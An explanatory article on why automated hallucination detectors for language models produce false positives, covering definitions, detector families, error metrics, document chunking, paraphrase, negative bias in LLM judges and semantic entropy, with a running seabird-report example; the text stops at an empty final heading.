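# Limitations of automated hallucination detectors: false positives and dependence on context

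## What hallucination detectors do and how their errors are counted

A hallucination detector is a program that labels or scores all or part of a language model's output as hallucinated or not. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not the facts are right, and their false or unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations. Companies use detectors to screen answers before customers read them, and researchers use them to rank models and to label more text than people could read.

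Detectors are still needed even as models improve. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), whose company sells the detector described in their paper *GauntletScore*, cite a leaderboard from October 2026. On it, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent when summarising documents. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, computes those rates with its own detector, so every correct summary that the detector wrongly flags raises a model's rate.

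Such a wrong flag is a false positive. Counting false positives takes a standard of correctness, and researchers use more than one.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. The meaning widened again with chatbots, which often answer without a source document, to cover fluent content that is factually wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and notes that others commonly define them as outputs not grounded in the training data or the prompt.

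The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it conflicts with the passage, while someone who studies question answering might not, since it is true.

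The two standards are usually called faithfulness and factuality. A statement is faithful if it agrees with a given source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world, even if the source doesn't mention it. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an article that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but not factual, and one that corrects the title is factual but not faithful.

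A detector checks a claim against a source. A claim is a single checkable statement taken from a longer response, and the source is whatever text is used for the check, whether a user supplied it or a search retrieved it. Even a short text can contain many claims. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) mentions a set of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that break down into 26 to 41 claims each. Some sentences contain no claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) includes only descriptions of a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it, and excludes advice, opinion and fiction.

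A claim can stand in three relations to a source. The source may establish it (supported), conflict with it (contradicted), or do neither (undetermined).

### The island example

Suppose a conservation body publishes a report on a seabird colony. It gives 412 nesting pairs on an island in 2019 and, many pages later, 309 pairs in 2024. It contains nothing about where the island lies. A language model summarises the report, and the summary includes these claims:

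- **Claim A**, "the colony shrank by a quarter", is supported, although no sentence in the report contains it. The reader has to bring the two counts together: 412 − 309 = 103, and 103 is exactly a quarter of 412.
- **Claim B**, "the island lies in the Irish Sea", is true but not in the report. It is undetermined.
- **Claim C**, "390 pairs in 2024", is contradicted.

Claim A is acceptable and claim C is wrong under either standard. Only the verdict on claim B depends on the standard. Flagging it is a false positive if the standard is factuality, but correct if the standard is faithfulness.

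*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the two standards into formulas for whole answers. An answer is hallucinated under the faithfulness formula if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not establish. It is hallucinated under the factual correctness formula if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. A summary made up of claims A and B is therefore hallucinated under the first formula but not the second. Liu and colleagues' definition is more lenient than the faithfulness formula, even when the report is the only reference. It sorts claims into true, false and unknown relative to a chosen reference and counts only the false ones as hallucinations, so claim B would be unknown and not a hallucination.

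The factual formula still depends on the reference, because it labels any claim that contradicts the reference a hallucination. If the wardens had counted 390 pairs and "309" were a misprint, claim C would be true, but the formula would still label it a hallucination.

In practice, many detectors reduce the three relations to two labels. The scoring rule in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) is typical. The prompt separates contradicted claims from those on which the text gives too little information, but the rule counts both against the answer. These two groups can differ greatly in size. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model responses against search results, the annotators found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The team then merged the last two labels because there were so few contradictions. About 94 percent of the resulting 144 "unsupported" claims were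 therefore ones the evidence had not settled. The models behind those claims date from 2024 or earlier and the proportions will have changed since, but "unsupported" still means only that the detector did not find support, not that the claim is false.

### Five families of detector

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of detectors and the benchmarks used to test them, sorts detection methods into sixteen classes. Five broader families are enough to explain where false positives come from. No detector has direct access to the truth, so each family measures a different proxy for it.

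The first family of detectors compares a claim with a source text, usually using an entailment model, also called an NLI model (for "natural language inference"), which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck is a simple example. A small language model scores the claim against each document, and the program labels the claim as supported if the highest score is above 0.5. Vectara's detector, HHEM, also belongs to this family; *GSAR* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned classifier that gives a yes-or-no label against a source text. These programs measure textual support, so Claim B should score low with all of them even if it is true.

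When no source is supplied, a detector can search for one. Song and colleagues' system extracts the claims from a response, enters each one as a Google query, collects up to ten results, and has a language model label the claim based on those results. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which one trained model handles the whole process. It takes a question and a response, writes out the claims, and groups those that concern the same entity. If the model has high confidence about a group, it judges the claims immediately. Otherwise, it runs a search and condenses the results into a short note, which it uses to check every claim in the group. The output is a list of claims, each marked supported or unsupported. In the paper's tests, this took about three searches per response, while five older systems used between 16 and 107. Search-based detectors measure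 whether a query found a page that a model then read as confirming the claim. Claim B probably passes, since maps and encyclopedias cover islands. Claim A may fail if the bird counts appear nowhere online except deep inside the report.

Other detectors use no outside text. They take a question and several answers that the same model gave to it, and return a score for how much the answers disagree. SelfCheckGPT, one of the best-known methods, needs only the text of the answers. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "309 pairs" and "three hundred and nine" count as the same answer, and then computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model answers the question about the 2024 count ten times. Ten answers of 309 give an entropy of 0. Five of 309, three of 390 and two of 400 give about 1.03, and ten different numbers give 2.30, the maximum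 for ten answers. The list of requirements in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, indicates that the standard version weights the answers by their probabilities. Perplexity, a related score, takes less computation because it needs only one answer. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment, so less probable wording gives a higher score. All these scores measure the model's confidence. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, and Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support.

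An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a claim is supported or true. It receives written instructions, the claim, and often a source. It returns a label or a score, sometimes with reasons, and this output is the model's opinion under a particular wording of the question. The EvoTrustRAG prompt, for example, instructs the judge to use only the supplied text, quote its evidence, and answer "supported" only if the entity, the value and the time period all match. RAGAS, a toolkit for systems that retrieve documents before answering, has a judge check an answer statement by statement and reports the fraction of statements that the documents support. Without a source, the judge can rely only on what it retained from training, and Qi and colleagues warn that one model's hallucination may then confirm another's.

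Internal-state probes use a language model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates how likely a statement is to be a hallucination. Developers usually fit it on examples that somebody has already labelled, but some methods don't need them. HaloScope, another entry in OpenHalDet, fits its classifier to provisional labels instead. A probe measures a pattern in activations that accompanied errors in the examples used to fit it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of most commercial models do not provide. Belikova and Rykov point out that some probes can run on a separate, open model that processes the same text, but the signal then comes from that model and should not be presented as the original model's.

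The types of detector overlap. A search-based detector usually ends with a step much like an LLM judge, and EigenScore measures disagreement among several answers using the model's activations rather than the answers' wording.

### How to count the errors

Each decision by a detector of any family falls into one of four cells. The table treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, meaning what the detector is looking for. Its numbers come from Hobbs and Hinson's test of a commercial model, which they call Reader A, on 558 claims from summaries of news articles. Human annotators had labelled 57 of the claims unsupported and 501 supported, and the published rates are exact enough to recover the counts.

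| | Claim is hallucinated | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | True positive (TP): 21 | False positive (FP): 13 |
| **Detector passes it** | False negative (FN): 36 | True negative (TN): 488 |

The common measures are ratios of these cells:

- Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 21/34 = 62%.
- Recall, the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 21/57 = 37%.
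- False positive rate, the share of correct claims that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 13/501 = 2.6%.
- F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 46%.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct claims that pass: ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] = 67%.

Precision and the false positive rate both count the 13 wrong flags, but as shares of different totals. The detector flagged 2.6 percent of the correct claims, and 38 percent of all its flags were wrong. The gap between these percentages depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are hallucinated in the setting where the detector runs.

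The list omits plain accuracy because a detector can score well on it without catching any hallucinations. Reader A was right on 509 of the 558 claims, or 91 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 90 percent. That program's balanced accuracy would have been 50 percent. The claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection of human-labelled datasets that ranks detectors by balanced accuracy. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses the same formula to stay comparable with earlier work.

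Balanced accuracy can also hide differences that matter to anyone who has to check the flags by hand, because fewer errors of one kind can offset more of the other. On a sample of 2,992 claims from all eleven datasets in the collection, Hobbs and Hinson measured a balanced accuracy of 78.7 for Reader A and 79.6 for Reader C, a general-purpose language model. But Reader C rejected 20.3 percent of the supported claims, nearly twice Reader A's 10.5 percent. Its score was still slightly higher because it caught 79.5 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 67.8 percent for Reader A.

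The measures so far all assume a yes-or-no decision. Many detectors instead produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. AUROC (the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct output, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector gives claims A, B and C scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and the standard is factuality, only C is a hallucination. C scores above A but below B, so one of the two pairs is in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector goes from flagging B and C to flagging nothing. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore produce many false positives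 or few, depending on the threshold in use.

The false positive rate also depends on whether a paper counts claims or whole responses. Valjakka and colleagues' formulas and the EvoTrustRAG rule both count a whole answer as bad if it contains a single bad claim. Under rules like these, one wrong flag among thirty correct claims makes the whole response a false positive, so the same detector can have a far higher false positive rate per response than per claim.

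The difference between papers most likely to mislead readers is which class they treat as positive. Valjakka and colleagues use "hallucinated", as the table above does. MiniCheck codes a supported claim as 1, and Hobbs and Hinson's "true-positive rate" is the share of supported claims that a detector keeps. With "supported" as the positive class, Reader A's F1 on the news summaries rises from 46 to 95 percent, even though its verdicts are unchanged. Its "false positive rate" rises from 2.6 to 63 percent, because the term now means the share of unsupported claims that Reader A accepted (36 of 57). Zheng and colleagues use a clearer name for this quantity, the False Support Rate. It measures misses, not false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, and so is AUROC if the scores are reversed along with the labels. For the other measures, the reader has to find out which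 class was positive and convert. For example, a true-positive rate of 89.5 percent for supported claims is a false positive rate of 10.5 percent for hallucinations.

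## Correct statements that the source supports indirectly or does not contain

Claim A in the island example, "the colony shrank by a quarter", is the kind of sentence people want from a summary because it is short, uses new words, and combines two facts that are many pages apart. A detector that compares claims with a source is likely to flag it for the same reasons.

### How a detector scores a claim against a long source

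An entailment model returns the probability that a claim follows from a source passage. If the passage gives the 2024 count as 309 pairs, the claim "309 pairs nested in 2024" should score close to 1 and "390 pairs nested in 2024" close to 0. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, subtracts the average score of all the claims in a response from 1, so four claims that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give the response a hallucination score of 0.3.

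Many of these models can read only a short text at a time. One version of MiniCheck takes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) of source text, which is roughly a page. For a longer source, the program cuts the text into chunks of complete sentences, scores the claim against every chunk, and keeps the highest score. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, write the rule as

A(d, c) = max over k of A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c)

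where A is the detector's output, c the claim, d the document and d⁽ᵏ⁾ its k-th chunk. Taking the maximum is sensible for most claims. Nearly all of a long report has nothing to do with any particular claim, so an average over chunks would sink every claim, and one good passage is usually enough to establish a fact. But the rule works only if a single chunk holds all the evidence.

No single chunk supports claim A. Suppose the program cuts the seabird report into twenty chunks, with the 2019 count in chunk 3 and the 2024 count in chunk 17. Chunk 3 gives 412 pairs and no later figure, so it can't establish a decline, and the claim might score 0.10 against it. Chunk 17 gives 309 pairs and no earlier figure, and the claim might score 0.15. The other eighteen chunks score lower still. The maximum is therefore 0.15, well below the usual threshold of 0.5, and the detector flags a correct claim.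 Each score is reasonable for its own chunk, and the error comes from using the highest one to judge whether the whole report supports the claim.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. If the summary had wrongly claimed that the colony shrank by a third, that claim would have scored about as low against chunks 3 and 17, because neither chunk contains anything that distinguishes a quarter from a third. Any threshold low enough to pass the true claim would probably pass the false one too.

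Some detectors search the source for relevant passages instead of scoring every chunk. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used a typical procedure in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. For each sentence of a summary, their program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a fixed number of neighbouring sentences on either side. It scores the summary sentence against each resulting snippet, keeps the highest score, and averages these scores over the summary. With two neighbours on each side, a snippet is five sentences long, so it cannot contain two counts that are pages apart. HalluScan's entailment method compares each claim with only the single most relevant passage.

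### What chunking costs

A model with a larger context window can read the whole report at once. Godbole and Jia used such a model, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, to measure the effect of chunking. They ran it on documents longer than 500 words, first whole and then in chunks of the size that the smaller MiniCheck models need. The detector and the claims were the same both times, so any difference in the results came from chunking.

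Godbole and Jia treat "supported" as the positive class, so the false positive rates below are 100 minus their true positive rates, and recall is their true negative rate. All figures are percentages.

| Claims | False positive rate, whole document | False positive rate, chunks | Recall, whole document | Recall, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (Wice) | 15.6 | 36.7 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
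| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 7.7 | 17.0 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| Meeting summaries (TofuEval-MeetingBank) | 9.4 | 18.0 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| News summaries (RAGTruth-CNN/DM) | 6.6 | 14.0 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Answers from AI search engines (ClaimVerify) | 9.7 | 10.1 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Mean of all twelve datasets | 13.6 | 20.7 | 64.3 | 69.0 |

The false positive rate rose on all twelve datasets. The increase was largest for the Wikipedia sentences, where the chunked detector flagged more than a third of the supported claims, and very small for the search-engine answers. Recall also rose, but mainly because the detector flagged more claims overall, with the share it labelled as supported falling by about 6 percentage points. On the RAGTruth news summaries, the false positive rate doubled while balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 77.4 to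 77.8, so a leaderboard based on balanced accuracy would have ranked the chunked version higher.

To check whether scattered evidence was the cause, Godbole and Jia looked for claims whose evidence had been split between chunks. They used ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in a given text. For each claim, they subtracted the highest share in any one chunk from the share in the whole document. A difference above zero means the claim's wording comes from more than one chunk. Among such claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10 percent of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the opposite direction stayed below 5 percent. Where the difference was zero, verdicts changed less than 10 percent of the time on 9 of the 11 datasets.

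This measure relies on matching words, so it finds a claim like "the colony had 412 pairs in 2019 and 309 in 2024". It could easily miss claim A, because "shrank by a quarter" appears in neither the whole report nor its chunks. The comparison of whole and chunked documents doesn't have this weakness and is stronger evidence.

Reading the whole document removes this source of false positives, and Godbole and Jia recommend it where possible. Claim A may still fail, because the model has to connect the two counts and do the arithmetic. Mujahid and colleagues found a related weakness in six detectors, whose scores became less reliable for summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source, as a sentence that condenses a whole chapter would.

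### Reworded claims

Claim A also shares few words with the report, which can mislead a detector even when all the evidence is in one place. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The survey counted 309 nesting pairs in 2024", and a summary repeats it but changes 309 to 390. Five of the false sentence's seven pairs of adjacent words ("the survey", "survey counted", "nesting pairs", "pairs in" and "in 2024") match the source, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 71 percent. Claim A has five such pairs. If only "the colony" occurs in the report, Claim A's ROUGE-2 precision is 20 percent. A detector that relied on overlap would score the false sentence higher than the true one.

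Godbole and Jia looked for this pattern in five detectors: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. They grouped the datasets by type of task and, within each group, sorted the claims into five bins by overlap with the source, measured as ROUGE-2 precision. All five detectors had higher false positive rates on supported claims with low overlap. They also missed many unsupported claims with high overlap, including about half of those in summaries and long answers. A small error is therefore more likely to pass in copied text than in fresh wording. Godbole and Jia point out that such detectors penalise systems for avoiding verbatim copying and for drawing valid conclusions, both of which users want.

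Wording may not fully explain the correlation across the bins. A claim that shares few words with its source often also requires more inference, and people may find it harder to label. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that some of the human labels could be wrong or ambiguous.

Mujahid and colleagues tested whether changes in wording alone affect detectors' scores. They took summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in seven ways meant to leave the facts intact. The rewrites included paraphrases, simpler sentences, synonyms and logically equivalent negations (such as "did not fail" for "succeeded"). Six detectors scored the original and rewritten versions. A detector that measured only factual support would give both versions the same score.

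None of the six detectors kept its scores stable throughout, but the size of the changes varied widely. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the legal summaries after paraphrase, compression or negation. BARTScore, which measures how probable the summary is given the source, fell on the legal summaries after nearly every kind of rewrite. UniEval's scores changed after most of the rewrites, and it failed on the negated versions in all three domains. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores barely changed except on negated versions, where they changed most in legal text.

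A lower score produces a false positive only if it falls below the detector's threshold. Some of the drops may also reflect real changes in meaning that the team missed, because it checked the rewrites with an entailment model, the same kind of tool it was testing.

Godbole and Jia tested the same MiniCheck model and found that it, too, flagged more supported claims when the overlap was low. If new wording alone hardly changes its scores, it probably struggles with these claims largely because they require inference. Claim A would then remain difficult for such a detector even if the summariser had kept closer to the report's vocabulary.

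Cruder detectors do fail on wording alone. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) built one without an entailment model to find invented figures and trends in summaries of financial reports. To check trends, it searches the summary for phrases such as "revenue increased" or "remained stable", takes the key word, and looks for exactly that word in the source. If the source has "revenue rose" and the summary has "revenue increased", the detector flags the phrase.

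Two people checked this detector on outputs from four models for a sample of 50 items. Li and Liu left out the cases on which the two disagreed, which left 110 judgments about trend claims. The detector had flagged 28 of these, and 9 of the flags were wrong. Eight of the 9 came from faithful paraphrase by the base model, which Li and Liu had not trained further on financial text. The sample is small, and leaving out the disputed cases probably makes the detector look better than it is. Paraphrase also does not fully explain the wrong flags, because the paper's examples include phrases like "remained stable" that were in the source, and the published rule should have passed those.

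The false positives were numerous enough to make the more reliable of two models look worse on trend claims. Over all 240 test summaries, the detector flagged trend claims as ungrounded in 17.9 percent of the base model's summaries and in 3.8 percent of those from a model trained on financial language. Li and Liu inspected a sample of the flags and concluded that the base model's true rate was near zero. The base model invented amounts of money in about 5 percent of its summaries, compared with 82.5 percent for the financially trained model.

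### Paraphrase and inference in medical notes

A larger example comes from medicine, where doctors' notes routinely translate what patients say into medical terms. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper from the company Augnito, tested LLM judges on notes that a language model had written from 100 transcripts of consultations. The first judge was instructed to mark any claim as hallucinated if the conversation did not state it directly. On average, it flagged 35.2 percent of the claims in a note, while human annotators flagged 10.4 percent.

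In one consultation, a patient with stomach pain mentioned nausea but no vomiting, and the judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was missing. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. The patient had also reported a penicillin allergy, but the judge flagged a plan to avoid penicillin-based treatment because the allergy was in a different section of the note's facts. This is the same problem as with claim A, but caused by the judge's instructions rather than a short window.

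If the averages are treated as shares of one pool of claims and the human labels as correct, the judge wrongly flagged at least 24.8 of every 100 claims. Under these assumptions, at least 70 percent of its flags were wrong, and its false positive rate was at least 28 percent.

The judge was following its instructions, so the result mostly reflects them. A second judge had a prompt that allowed paraphrase and reasonable medical inference, along with a database of medical terms and drug names. It flagged 9.1 percent of claims, close to the human figure, but similar averages don't prove that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims.

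A lenient judge may accept unsupported details, and the paper's sample note contains an example. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, so the phrase adds a daily quantity he never mentioned. It looks like a translation into medical language, which the second prompt tells the judge to accept.

### The lean towards "False"

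LLM judges can also reject true claims because they are biased towards answering "False". Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, tested models from 2023 for this bias. They took yes-or-no questions that came with a relevant text and turned each into two statements, "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, and judging either one requires the same knowledge, so an unbiased judge should make about as many mistakes on the true statements as on the false ones.

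| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

Rejected true statements count as false positives here, although the paper calls them false negatives. All three models rejected more true statements than they accepted false ones. In one case, ChatGPT read a passage about quartz and rejected both statements of a pair. The questions often needed several steps of reasoning, as claim A does, and this tendency was weaker on an easier set of questions. When the models first rewrote the text and the statement, ChatGPT's rejections of true statements fell to 38 percent, but GPT-4's rose to 45 percent.

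In a follow-up, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller models. They asked each question twice, once as a yes-or-no question and once as a choice between two written-out answers. The models favoured the negative answer more in the yes-or-no format, which suggests that part of the bias is a preference for the word "no". The bias was strongest when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. Supplying a text that contained the answer reduced the bias but did not remove it, so a judge given the source should be less affected than one without it.

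*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tended to answer "no" regardless of what that answer implied, including in tasks about contracts. This tendency improved accuracy when a model had been accepting too many false statements. None of the models in these three papers is current, and today's judge models may have a weaker or different bias.

### True statements that the source does not contain

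Suppose a detector reads the whole report, copes with rewording and has no lean towards "False". It will still flag claim B, "the island lies in the Irish Sea", because the report contains nothing about where the island is. The reasoning behind that flag runs as follows:

1. The report does not state that the island lies in the Irish Sea.
2. So the report does not support claim B.
3. A claim that the source does not support is a hallucination.
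4. A hallucination is an error.
5. So claim B is an error.

2 does not always follow from 1. If the report gave the island's coordinates, claim B would follow from them even though no sentence stated it. The report in the example gives no coordinates, so 2 holds.

Premise 3 is a definition that groups undetermined claims with contradicted ones, as many detectors do. *D-Score* (2026), which describes a detector based on a model's internal states, groups them too, but its narrower category of "internal hallucination" also requires the model to assign the claim a low degree of belief. That category would exclude a true addition to which the model assigns high confidence.

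The argument fails as a general rule because premise 4 uses "hallucination" in a different sense from premise 3. In premise 3, the word means only that a statement lacks support, while premise 4 needs it to mean that the statement is wrong. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add to it. Valjakka and colleagues stress that an extrinsic addition can be true. Cao and colleagues make the same point in the title of their 2022 paper, *Hallucinated but Factual*.

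An entailment score cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one when the source supports neither. The report gives no more support to "the island lies in the Irish Sea" than to "the island lies in the Baltic Sea", so both should score low. A model that separates contradicted from undetermined claims would label both undetermined. Determining which is correct requires evidence from outside the report.

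The problem is common in tests that compare answers with very short references. If the question is how many pairs nested in 2024 and the reference is "309", the answer "309 pairs, on an island in the Irish Sea" is correct but goes beyond the reference. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 model answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with automatic ones. Methods that required the reference to support everything in the answer mostly made false-positive errors. For most combinations of judge and answering model, a prompt that asked about factual correctness agreed better with the human labels than one that asked about faithfulness. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and capability alone did not determine the size of the bias.

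However, a detector is sometimes right to flag a true statement that the source does not contain. A summary of a witness statement should convey what the witness said. If it includes a true detail that the witness never mentioned, it falsely implies that the detail came from the statement, and a lawyer may attribute it to the witness. In such settings, premise 4 follows from the task itself.

The same holds for medical records. Even the lenient prompt in *Beyond Literal Summarization* requires a flag for any specific drug, dose or duration with no equivalent in the conversation. The patient might take the drug, but a doctor relying on the note needs to know that nobody discussed it. The paper is less strict about advice. Its lenient judge accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist", which the physician had not mentioned, because it matched clinical guidelines. The advice may be sound,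 but a hospital could reasonably want it flagged because the note records it as part of the physician's plan.

For claim B, the choice depends on whether the reader treats the summary as information about the colony or as an account of the report. The island's location does no harm to someone who wants to know about the colony, but someone checking what the conservation body published needs to know that it came from elsewhere. A label such as "not in the report" would suit both readers, whereas "hallucinated" could lead the first to discard a true statement.

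## Correct statements that the model finds improbable

A detector without access to the seabird report or a search engine can still check the claim that the colony had 309 pairs in 2024. It can ask a language model the question several times, or look at the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and treat low confidence as a sign of error. It will therefore flag correct statements whenever the model's confidence in them is low.

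### From token probability to semantic entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain why these probabilities contain information about whether a statement is true. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has processed many texts about Messi should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one the model picks may well be wrong.

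The simplest detectors turn each token's probability p into a penalty, −ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as p falls. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.02 gives 3.91. Manakul and colleagues score a sentence by its average penalty or by its highest one. Suppose a model writes "The island lies in the Irish Sea", with a probability of 0.02 for "Irish" and 0.9 for each of the other six words. The average penalty is 0.65 and the highest is 3.91, whether or not "Irish" is correct.

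These scores require the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, but SelfCheckGPT needs only text. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more in response to the same request, with more randomness in its word choice. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the original with each new passage. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them, including an entailment model and an LLM judge. In the judge version, an LLM decides whether each new passage supports the sentence, and SelfCheckGPT records 0 for yes and 1 for no, then averages the results.

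This rule treats an omission like a disagreement. Suppose a short biography correctly says that its subject kept bees, and 16 of the 20 new biographies don't mention it. The sentence scores 0.8, close to the maximum, although nothing contradicts it. The entailment version has no fixed penalty for omissions, because it compares only the "entailed" and "contradicted" scores and ignores "neutral".

The original test could reveal little about such false positives. It used 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written about subjects from Wikipedia. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73 percent of them, so flagging every sentence would have been right 73 percent of the time. The team also chose subjects with long articles to avoid very obscure ones, whose true details are probably the most likely to vary between samples.

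Semantic entropy deals with a different weakness of token probabilities. A model can be sure that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove this variation in three steps:

1. The program samples several answers to the same question. Their main experiments used ten.
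2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The program compares every new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. It computes H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

In the "discrete" version, p is the group's share of the answers, as in the earlier seabird example. *HalluScan* also divides H by the logarithm of the number of answers, so the result lies between 0 and 1. H can also be converted to e^H, the effective number of different meanings. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) interpret a related score, which they compute from a model's activations, in the same way.

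### Two questions with misleading scores

There are six primes between 10 and 30: 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for one of them, and it answers 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 twice each. Each answer forms its own group with p = 0.2, so

H = −5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) = ln 5 = 1.61.

The effective number of meanings is five, and the HalluScan version of the score is 0.70. A detector with a threshold of, say, 1.0 would flag all ten answers, even though they are all correct.

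Suppose someone asks the same model how many pairs nested on the seabird island in 2024, and it gives the same wrong answer, 390, every time. The answers form one group with p = 1, so H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, and the detector does not flag the error.

Semantic entropy is still in use, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of the guessing it was designed to detect. Asked for the capital of Canada, a model answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouped by meaning, these answers have an entropy of 1.04, which correctly suggests that the model is guessing. But the ten correct answers in the primes example have a higher entropy, 1.61, so a threshold low enough to flag the four wrong answers also flags the ten correct ones.

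### Three causes of low confidence

The model has low confidence in the Canada example because it lacks the knowledge, and in the primes example because the question has many right answers. Confidence can also be low because a right answer can be worded in many ways, or because the right wording is rare. Only a lack of knowledge makes an error likely, and the score alone does not indicate which cause applies.

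Even when the model does lack knowledge, some of its answers may be right. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In the earlier example, where five of ten answers were 309 and the entropy was 1.03, a detector with a threshold of 1.0 would flag the correct answer, 309, along with the wrong numbers.

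Statisticians call uncertainty from limited information epistemic and uncertainty in the data themselves aleatoric. A question with several right answers produces the aleatoric kind. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't distinguish the two, and they had to work around this when they applied it to biographies. If a model rewrites a sentence from a biography, it may write about the person's family one time and profession the next, and both sentences can be true even though they differ in meaning. The team therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions. This helps if the questions are narrow, such as "In which year was she born?" A broader question, such as "What did she do in the 1990s?", still has many right answers.

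Grouping answers by meaning should remove differences in wording, but only if the entailment model groups them correctly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a false positive. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers into separate groups and predicted a hallucination. If a third of the answers gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.64. The reference answer was 1998, and the paper comments that the difference was probably irrelevant to the question.

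### Which correct words get flagged

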